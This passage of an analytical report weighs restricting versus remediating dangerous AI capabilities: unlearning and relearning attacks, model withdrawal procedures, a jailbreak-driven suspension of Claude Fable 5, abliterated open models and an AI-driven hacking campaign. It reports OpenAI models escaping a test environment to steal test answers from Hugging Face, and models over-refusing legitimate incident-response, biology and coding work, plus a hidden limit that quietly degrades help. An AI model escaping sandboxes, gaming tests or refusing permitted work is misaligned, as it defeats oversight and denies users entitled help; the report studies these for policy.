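Here g is the direction that most quickly makes the model worse at the forget set, and η sets the size of the step. G measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying g by the inverse, G⁻¹, shrinks the changes that would alter those outputs most. If g contains a change of 1 for each of two weights, but the retain set outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first, K-FADE changes the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. For a language model, G would be far too large to store, so K-FADE approximates it.

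K-FADE lowered Zephyr's biology score to 30.1%, about as low as RMU did. But it changed the model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions.

The method gives open weights no better protection. After 200 steps of further training on related biology papers, nearly all the lost knowledge returned. Training on Wikipedia articles restored less of the knowledge than it did in models treated with the other methods.

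However, a provider that keeps the weights can repeat the removal cheaply. It stores the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, and adds that difference to any version that a customer has fine-tuned:

protected version = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Applying the difference suppressed the biology knowledge again, even in a model that McKinney and colleagues had fine-tuned on part of the forget set. This worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or another earlier method. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could apply the difference automatically after each job, without repeating the whole unlearning process.

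### Working on the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues found that changes last longer in minor directions than in dominant ones, so they designed a method that subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the forget loss. Unlearning then happens mostly in the minor directions.

Adding this step to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning only slightly, from 54.6% to 53.9%. The best results came from combining the step with a different forget loss and an earlier technique that filters the training signal in a similar way. That combination lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.6% to 25.9%, and relearning raised it only to 31.6%. MMLU fell by less than half a point.

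This is the strongest 2026 result on a test that uses the Deeb and Roger split, but it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and attacks with a limited budget. Earlier defences held up poorly when Qi and colleagues varied the attack, so outsiders would need to try to break this one before a developer relied on it.

### Why losing the information may not be enough

All these tests are meant to show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that completely removing the knowledge does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back.

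Information is measured here as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. The simplest example is a model with a single weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs a × X.

The developer releases the model with a = 0. The model then outputs 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. The developer can reach a = 0 without using the dangerous data, in which case the weight contains no information about that data either, and by both measures there is nothing left to remove.

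An attacker now trains the model on one example. The error is ½(a·X − Y)², which equals ½(a − 1)² because Y = X and X is +1 or −1. At a = 0, the slope of this error is −1. A training step of size 1 subtracts the slope from the weight, which gives a = 0 − (−1) = 1. The output now equals X, so the model answers every question correctly after one step.

Recovery was fast because the input already contained everything the model needed, and only one connection was missing. A large language model may also recover quickly if it has lost the facts about one dangerous procedure but retains knowledge of the related science.

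A second example shows that two models with no information left can respond differently to retraining. Let the output be a × b × X, where a and b are weights. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one training step again restores the capability completely. If both weights are 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so training that follows the slope never changes them. Both models output 0 for every input, so no test of their answers could tell them apart.

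It follows that having no information left about a capability does not guarantee that a model will need more than one training step to learn it. Rosati and colleagues describe this as a limit on what a developer can certify, and they accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down. A guarantee would also need to account for how the model responds to training.

They found the same effect in real models. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but respond differently to training. In a very small language model that had unlearned a task, switching to an equivalent set of weights cut the training needed to recover it from 280 steps to 25, although this was a single comparison. They also tested the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological threats. After a similar switch and 293 training steps, it answered 69.3% of the training questions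 correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On questions it had not trained on, it still trailed the unfiltered model, 54% to 60%.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the advantage of filtering in such tests may come largely from the form of the weights. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what their runs support, because the attack was short and they repeated it only three times. But their results weaken the case for treating slow recovery of a capability as proof that filtering or unlearning has worked.

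In the small language model, the unlearned version took about 252 steps to recover the task, while a version that had never learned it took only about 75. The switch of weights removed most of the delay, so recovering more slowly than a model that never had the knowledge does not show that the knowledge is gone. Fast recovery is good evidence that knowledge remains, but slow recovery shows only that the attacks in the test were slow. Testers should therefore try several kinds of attack and report the fastest recovery.

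### Where weak unlearning is enough

If users cannot train a hosted model, an attacker can only prompt it, so hiding knowledge from every prompt is almost as effective as removing it. RMU may be adequate for such a model, provided that the model passes the second stage of testing with questions in many forms.

Unlearning also makes a service less dependent on its filters. If a filter misses a request about a pathogen, a model trained only to refuse may answer in full once somebody gets around the refusal. A model that can no longer use the knowledge can reveal much less. People who try to distil the model from its answers also get less of that knowledge, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues' fresh model learns little of what its teacher's outputs leave out.

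The protection ends if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can train the capability back in. Users can also supply the missing facts in their prompts, as they can with a filtered model.

Companies also regularly train their hosted models further to improve them, and the experiments with general instructions and Wikipedia articles suggest that this could bring the removed knowledge back. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a removal on the model that users will receive, after all other training. For a hosted model, this would mean repeating the tests on every new version and, where necessary, unlearning the subject again before release.

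## Withdrawing a capability from services and copies already in use

Unlearning takes time, and a company that discovers a dangerous capability in a popular model may need to act the same day. If the model is hosted, the company can cut off access first and repair the model afterwards, but it has no such control over copies people have downloaded.

### A procedure for withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity incident response for AI companies' hosted models. Its framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Execution includes both deciding to restrict a model and restricting it.

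During preparation, the company works out what harm its model could do, what evidence would trigger a response and who has the authority to order it. For biological weapons, one possible trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a new dangerous pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting and limit the model to customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else would get the previous model until the company solved the problem. Customers in critical services also need a fallback for a complete shutdown, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

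Monitoring includes watching requests and answers, collecting reports from users and researchers, and continuing to test the model after release. A model can become more capable when people connect it to new tools, so test results from launch day may no longer be accurate. Staff start to ignore alarms when too many are false. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

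A company may have to decide quickly whether to withdraw a model. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning. When more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit shuts out all but essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without further approval, which works only if the company has granted that authority in advance.

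Once the company decides to act, it first contains the harm and then repairs the cause. Closing the account of someone who is designing a pathogen may contain the harm, unless that person has already shared the design. Either way, the company needs to change the model or its safeguards so that the next person can't do the same.

Recovery includes testing the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the service. The company also tells its customers what happened and investigates why its earlier tests missed the problem. Some models may never be safe enough to restore. A company could restore a model too early because its contracts promise customers a minimum amount of service, so the paper recommends writing exceptions into those contracts.

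### The range of responses

O'Brien, Ee and Williams sort the possible responses into five groups.

| Response | What the company does | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain people, or keeps access only for an approved list | Verified identities and a list of essential customers |
| Limits on volume | Caps requests per hour or the number of applications that use the model | Records of each customer's use |
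| Limits on functions | Filters answers, turns off fine-tuning or shortens the text the model can process | Tested filters and separate controls for each function |
| Limits on purposes | Bans high-stakes uses or disconnects the model from other software | Terms of use and knowledge of what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, sometimes with earlier versions, or destroys it | Fallbacks, contracts that allow it and a person authorised to order it |

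A company can combine these responses. For example, it could cap requests from everyone except emergency services and energy companies on its approved list. Narrow limits harm customers less than a shutdown would, but they require more preparation because the company must be able to tell its users apart.

Limiting access to approved customers can also fail. In another of the paper's cases, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a different company's model. The second company considers keeping access for approved customers, but shuts the model down for everyone because it decides the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

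### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department export order that took effect immediately and required it to tell foreign users from Americans. Anthropic could not do this, so it had to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

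Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all releases of leading models.

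The public evidence about the jailbreak comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. If its tests are right, the suspension denied attackers very little, because Opus 4.8 could do the same work and stayed online throughout. But Fable had been public for only three days, and officials could not rule out that the method would unlock more dangerous skills. Anthropic answered that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills.

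To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic describes no change to the model's weights. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead.

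Access returned in stages. After granting Mythos 5 a partial exemption, the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable came back on Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the suspension began. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

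Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort those attacks take and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. If the government had accepted such a scale before June, it could have given both sides a threshold for shutting the model down, though they might still have disagreed about the scores.

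### Narrowing one function

When Fable returned in July with a new classifier, people who had used it for debugging lost some of the help it gave them before the suspension but could still use the rest of the service. The classifier was therefore a small-scale form of remediation.

Anthropic also limited Fable's help with biology without taking the model offline. From launch, filters sent many biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company loosened these filters on August 7, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, questions about symptoms and laboratory results were among those that would reach Fable more often.

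The company later loosened its hacking filters too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users can look for software flaws with that version but cannot develop exploits with it. A provider that can adjust functions separately has less reason to shut down a whole model, as long as its filters can tell which requests are dangerous.

### Customers and resellers

Companies have found it easy to withdraw models that few people depended on. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that other companies had little time to build on either model.

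Claude Fable 5 was only three days old when Anthropic suspended access to it, but some companies' software may already have switched to it automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to look for every tool that used the models, including tools that reached them through another supplier. A business could keep running by moving to Opus 4.8, but it might first have to check that the replacement met its data rules and its promises to customers.

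Cloud companies that resell a model have to stop serving it too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some suppliers might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer took steps to stop them. If a partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer also needs a contract that requires the partner to comply with a withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend agreeing on these terms before an emergency.

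Unauthorised resellers are a problem mainly when a provider restricts particular users. The networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found can replace a closed account with another, but they can't sell access to a model that the provider has withdrawn completely.

A developer that withdraws a capability loses revenue and may lose customers to a less careful rival, so it may wait too long to act. McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal even after access resumed. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that AI companies could share the losses through mutual insurance clubs, as shipowners do. The clubs would need rules to stop reckless companies from relying on the others to pay.

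### Who can order a withdrawal

The order against Anthropic was the first known time the US government used export controls on a particular leading AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig. The government did not have to publish its evidence or say in advance what standard a model must meet.

The European Union has a more gradual procedure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task. The office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems.

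The Commission can also take a model off the market. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

That power appears to be unused so far, but the Commission began using its power to request information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked one group of companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security and monitoring after release, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright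 and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that the requests did not mean any company had broken the law.

Arab48 notes that the exemptions from these rules for open-weight models do not cover those that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The Commission could therefore order the developer of such a model to stop offering it in the EU. But recalling downloaded weights would require every holder to delete their copy, and nobody has a complete list of holders.

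### Copies that people have downloaded

In 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and obtained dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. After Amazon's finding, Anthropic could repair Fable for all its users at once. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could only have released a corrected version that people might choose to download, because published weights cannot be recalled. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open models from their framework for this reason.

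**Removal from hosting sites.** Hugging Face can take down a model or limit who may download it, which makes the model harder for casual users to find. But it would have many models to check. In May 2026 it listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A later CBS News count of more than 8,000 suggests the number was still rising quickly.

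These figures count listings, which may include several versions of the same model, and do not measure how many people use the models for harm. Some people have good reasons to use such models. For example, police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, and a general ban would hinder that work too.

Taking down the altered copies would not achieve much while the originals remained available. Removing a model's refusals once required an expert, but a free tool can now do it in as little as a few minutes. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was preparing to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face began removing altered models. To prevent new altered copies, a site would have to remove the original models too, which would affect every legitimate user. Even then, people who already had the originals could still alter them.

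**Action by cloud providers.** If someone runs a downloaded model on rented computers, the cloud provider can close the account after a report of misuse, and police may be able to trace an attack to that provider. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest identity checks for higher-risk customers, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. These checks could catch a large criminal service but not small groups of hackers, some of whom can run a smaller model on their own machines.

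**Licence terms.** A developer can forbid using the model for attacks in the licence that comes with the weights, and sue a company that breaks it. This gives a business with a known address and assets a reason to stop. Hackers who hide their identities and already break the law have little reason to care about a licence, and the developer usually can't see what they do with the model.

Moonshot and Tencent have reduced the hacking skills of their newer models, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has done the same. Ordinary users may switch to a safer successor because it is better at their work, which would leave fewer people running the old model carelessly, but attackers can keep the old one. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek for its low running costs and weak safeguards, even though Kimi K3 is more powerful, according to NDTV's *Chinese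 Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. A filtered successor would have to be much cheaper or more useful for these hackers to switch.

### The DeepSeek attacks of October 2026

On October 29, CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, mainly using a DeepSeek model. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 organisations in the United States, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

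CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets had been compromised, though it was only moderately confident about some of those intrusions. It confirmed that the attackers had gone on to work inside the networks of nine organisations.

A person directed the attacks through ARTEX, a program that gives AI models hacking tools and divides an attack into tasks for several agents. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* describes how the agents tried several routes into a network at once and changed their approach when one failed. CrowdStrike said that ARTEX could enter more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a human attacker typically entered up to 40.

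It is not publicly clear whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, another company's hosted copy or downloaded weights. DeepSeek or another host could close accounts on its own service. Either might notice an operation this large, since the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. If the group ran the model on its own computers, neither company could stop it.

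ARTEX's developer withdrew its code in October because of the misuse, but copies, including a commercial edition, still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The program can work with models from several companies, and Vapor Panda used a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify. If one provider had cut the group off, the group could probably have continued with another.

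Withdrawing a capability does less good if misusers switch to another model, but that model may be weaker or more expensive. TeamT5 said that hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past. It had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. Some hackers use Western models anyway. TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company.

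## Side effects on defenders, researchers and competition

Most people who ask an AI model about hacking or biology mean no harm, so measures against misuse affect many of them too. These side effects are the "use" side of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They are harder to observe than an attack because people who get a refusal usually find another way to do the work.

### Counting the cost

The cost of a filter or an access rule to legitimate users is roughly:

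cost = legitimate requests × share blocked × (value of the model's help − value of the best alternative) + cost of switching

Suppose a service receives 10,000 legitimate security requests a week, and a new filter blocks 30% of them. The model would have saved users two hours of work on each blocked request. If an older model handles those requests instead and saves an hour and a half on each, users lose 1,500 hours a week. If the older model refuses too and users have no other help, they lose 6,000 hours a week.

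Remediation creates most of the work of switching models. If 400 customers have already built the model into their software and each needs 20 hours to replace it, withdrawal adds 8,000 hours of work. Restriction avoids this work, but it also prevents uses that nobody has discovered yet. Those lost uses are harder to measure, because a provider can look up how its customers used a capability before withdrawing it, but nobody has records of how people would have used one they never had. Comparisons based only on measured losses will therefore tend to understate the losses from restriction.

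| Cost to legitimate users | Restriction | Remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | From launch | From the day of the change |
| Applications and identity checks | Yes | Yes, if vetted users keep access |
| Uses nobody has discovered yet | Often the largest cost | Smaller, because people have had time to experiment |
| Broken software and contracts | Little | Often the largest cost |
| Weaker skills in nearby subjects | From training-data filtering | From unlearning |

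Security leaders warned in an open letter to the US government that the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could weaken defenders while their adversaries kept advancing, DIGIT reported.

Fear of a similar order could also change how companies build their next models. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts worried that developers would remove skills that defenders already relied on. One of them, Katie Moussouris, said any fix for the problem would make the model less useful to defenders. Counting refusals would miss this loss, because a model without the skill may try to help but do the job badly.

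### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI (2026) later said the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had been testing their hacking skills with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

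Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face started with leading commercial models. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the tools the attacker used to control compromised machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. In a later report, Hugging Face said the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face also complained in the report that the safeguards treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", as quoted in *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging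 Face*, an article by the security company PromptArmor.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company. The agents reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted technical traces that can help defenders recognise the same attacker. The company says it did in hours what would usually take days.

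Using AI agents cut the work from days to hours, but that saving does not show how much the refusals hurt the company. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost before it switched models, or whether Claude would have done the work better. The loss may have been small, since the company had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A hospital that needed to analyze the same logs might have lacked those resources and had no alternative.

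Hugging Face also has an interest in promoting open models, which are central to its business. Even so, it wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check, before an attack, a model they can run themselves.

In an interview for CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik said that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models. GLM-5.2 was free to download, so blocking the same level of help on Claude did little to hinder attackers. But Fable is more capable than GLM-5.2, and its filters still keep attackers from using the additional capability.

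### What vetted access might have changed

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted access programme only after the incident. Hugging Face would probably have met fewer refusals if either OpenAI or Anthropic had approved it earlier. The Defense tier of Anthropic's current programme covers incident response and malware analysis, which is close to what Hugging Face needed.

PromptArmor reports that in July Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5. Approval might therefore have helped with Opus but not with Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model. PromptArmor adds that users still reported blocks on the models with relaxed safeguards.

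Vetting also helps only defenders who apply before they need access. A company that discovers an intrusion at the weekend can't wait for someone to check its identity and reasons for wanting access. Large security teams will probably already have approval, but a small business may not know it needs approval until it is first attacked.

Sending data to a provider is also a problem because logs of an attack can contain working passwords and customer information. PromptArmor reports that customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic log their requests and have staff review them. Anthropic's newer monitoring trial would leave those records in the customer's own storage, but the model would still have to read the attack logs on the provider's computers. Some defenders will therefore want their own model, no matter how well vetting works.

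### How often filters block legitimate work

Independent measurements of how often AI models wrongly refuse security and biology requests are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's own figures and individual users' complaints.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this overall rate is a poor guide to how often they block defenders. If 1 in 100 sessions involved legitimate security work, and the classifiers interrupted 80% of those sessions and 2% of all others, the overall rate would be only 2.8%.

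The 85% drop in diverted biology requests after Anthropic loosened Fable's filters in August is more informative. If the company's tests resemble real use, Anthropic was later willing to let Fable answer about six of every seven biology requests that the original filters diverted.

One complaint came from Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to plan a rewrite of the program in another programming language. The request concerned biology only because of the program's purpose, but the safeguards immediately rejected it and gave him the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. This was a reasonable alternative, since Patro had already used Opus models to rewrite similar software.

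In April, the security practitioner Graham Helton was blocked when he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that a programmer's version-control software runs automatically (Helton, 2026, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). The error message invited him to apply for Anthropic's verification programme.

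These cases show which kinds of harmless requests the filters can block, but not how often they block them. People are also more likely to write about a refusal than about a request that worked.

General descriptions of the filters differ too. One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* says that Fable's safeguards essentially prevented any use for cybersecurity. In later guidance, Anthropic says that anyone can use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and sort security alerts, but that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works. The filters changed several times in between, so both descriptions could have been accurate when written.

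A better study would collect real requests from working biologists and security staff, and have independent experts remove any that a provider should refuse. The researchers would run the rest through each version of a model, count how many it blocked, and check whether the fallback model completed the requested work. They would also test the same versions with requests from simulated attackers, since a provider can reduce wrongful refusals by weakening its filters.

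### The dispute over open weights

On July 24, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison thinks the letter was meant to prevent a ban or limits on open weights, which he calls a reasonable concern after what happened to Fable 5 (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

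The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, for reasons of defence, transparency and access.

The best argument for open models is that defenders need AI comparable to the advanced models attackers use, and nobody can list every defender in advance. Hugging Face could start using GLM-5.2 without asking permission. But attackers do not need permission either, and the repair backlog from Project Glasswing leaves them many flaws to look for. Open models may therefore help people who investigate attacks more than people who have to fix the software.

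The signatories argue that transparency lets a large community examine open models and strengthen their safeguards. Outside testers have found serious weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models, but finding a weakness does not repair copies that people have already downloaded.

The case for access is that open-weight models can lower costs and let organisations adapt a model to their own needs, keep their data private and avoid relying on one supplier. The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The June suspension supports this warning, since every customer lost access to Fable because of one government letter. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it.

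Anthropic did not sign the letter. It says it supports open models without dangerous capabilities. There is a good case for this position, because most of the benefits listed in the letter do not require a model that can write exploits. For example, a hospital that wants to summarise patient records on its own computers needs privacy and a low price, and an open model without that skill can still provide both.

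Anthropic's position works only if developers can separate dangerous skills from useful ones. The filtering experiments are fairly encouraging for biology, but Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot's filtering.

Separating the skills could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face needed a model that understood exploits, and a model too weak to write exploits might also be unable to explain them. Researchers could test this by giving the attack logs to filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model and comparing the results. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of GLM-5.2's usefulness to Hugging Face would remain after filtering.

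The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" but do not say at what level of capability they would want a developer to withhold weights. Anthropic's position depends on the threshold for "dangerous", which it does not define, and a strict threshold would hold back its competitors. DeepSeek's release tiers suggest that a company can publish most of its models and still set conditions for the most capable ones.

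### Control over access

A company that decides who may use a capability gains power over people who need it. An independent security tester can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, but only organisations can get Red Team access. The tester therefore has to compete for work against firms with better tools. A European bank that wants to use Claude to test its payment systems may need the Specialized tier, which requires approval from both a company and a government in another country.

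The same companies also earn money from restricted models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed in July that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly in revenue from AI models and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter a week later, which fits poorly with that account of its motives, though a company can profit from a restriction it didn't seek.

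The letter's supporters also have commercial interests. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if they relied on a few providers. Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives are weak evidence of who is right.

Anthropic's prices have so far fallen despite restricted access. Mythos 5.2 costs vetted customers about a third of what Mythos Preview did seven months earlier. Competition may explain the fall, or the model may be cheaper to run. Open-weight models have followed within months, which also limits how long one company can be the only supplier of a skill. If governments banned capable open weights, vetted customers would have fewer alternatives, and the companies that grant access could raise prices more easily.

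If security firms without vetted access lost customers to otherwise similar firms that had it, that would be better evidence, because the access rules would be the likely cause. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish how many applicants they reject, how long decisions take and how applicants can appeal.

### Research by outsiders

Almost everything outside researchers know about unlearning comes from open-weight models, because customers of hosted models normally cannot run relearning tests. Research on removal also needs models that have the knowledge in the first place. If every developer filtered the training data for its open models well, researchers would have safer models to build on but fewer realistic ones for testing removal methods.

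Refusals also interfere with simpler tests. When Claude Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI's hacking benchmark, they showed that the safeguards worked against the benchmark's requests, but only a tester with special access could measure what the model could do without those safeguards.

Withdrawing a model can cut off research on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but safety researchers have good reason to study a model that has broken out of a test. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved during the incident. Such arrangements preserve some outside scrutiny, but the company chooses who does it, and other researchers have to rely on the published findings.

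Another of Anthropic's safeguards could make research results unreliable. The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* quotes the documentation for Fable, which describes limits on the model's help with developing advanced language models, including work such as designing training systems and specialised chips. When Fable's filters block a question about hacking, the user learns that a weaker model will answer. According to The Digger, users get no notice when the limits on AI development take effect, and the model just becomes less helpful.

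A hidden limit is harder to get around because people probing it can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. But it can also mislead honest researchers. For example, a university team testing how well Fable designs a training system could mistake the limit for a lack of ability and report that AI is further from improving itself than it is.

Anthropic says in its documentation that recent models can accelerate their own development, and that the limits are meant to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, which already forbid using Claude to build competing models. The Digger describes the limits as an attempt to protect a commercial lead. The limits can serve both purposes. Anthropic could reduce the harm to research by giving approved evaluators a version without the limits, or by telling them when the limits had affected an answer.

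### Customers who switch

Safeguards can also push legitimate users towards models with fewer of them. CNA reported in July that GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts on developer platforms such as OpenRouter within weeks of its launch. It nearly matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and cost less. Many customers would probably have chosen it for its price alone, so the charts do not show how many switched because other models refused their requests.

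Sacks, an adviser, said on social media that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. This is a single account rather than a controlled test.

Changes to the filters could provide better evidence. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology safeguards in August, which gave biologists more help without requiring a price change. If biologists then returned to Fable in greater numbers than other customers did, the old filters had probably driven some of them away. Anthropic has the usage records to make this comparison, and publishing the results would help other providers set their own filters.

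A customer's switch to an equally good model can raise the risk for others, even though the customer loses little and the switch therefore counts as nearly harmless in the cost formula. The original provider can no longer see that customer's requests, which makes it harder to learn to tell normal security work from an attack. A company that builds a public service on an open-weight model has to supply its own filters, and it may do this badly or not at all. The switch also moves revenue to a developer that has spent less on safeguards, which gives its rivals a reason to spend less too.

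## Comparing the two approaches with numbers

Criminals can switch models as easily as paying customers can, and blocking them on one model prevents no harm if they get the same help from another. A rough calculation shows how much this matters to a company or government choosing between restriction and remediation.

### A simple comparison

Suppose a government has one team and must choose between two jobs for it. The team could help a provider add filters to a hosted model that people already use for hacking (remediation), or it could persuade another developer to delay publishing the weights of a new model with the same hacking skill (restriction).

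Remediation averts this much harm:

h₁ × e × (1 − d) × T

Restriction averts this much:

m × h₂ × [L + a × (T − L)]

All the inputs are illustrative, not estimates. A unit of harm could stand for $1 million of damage.

| Input | Meaning | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|---|
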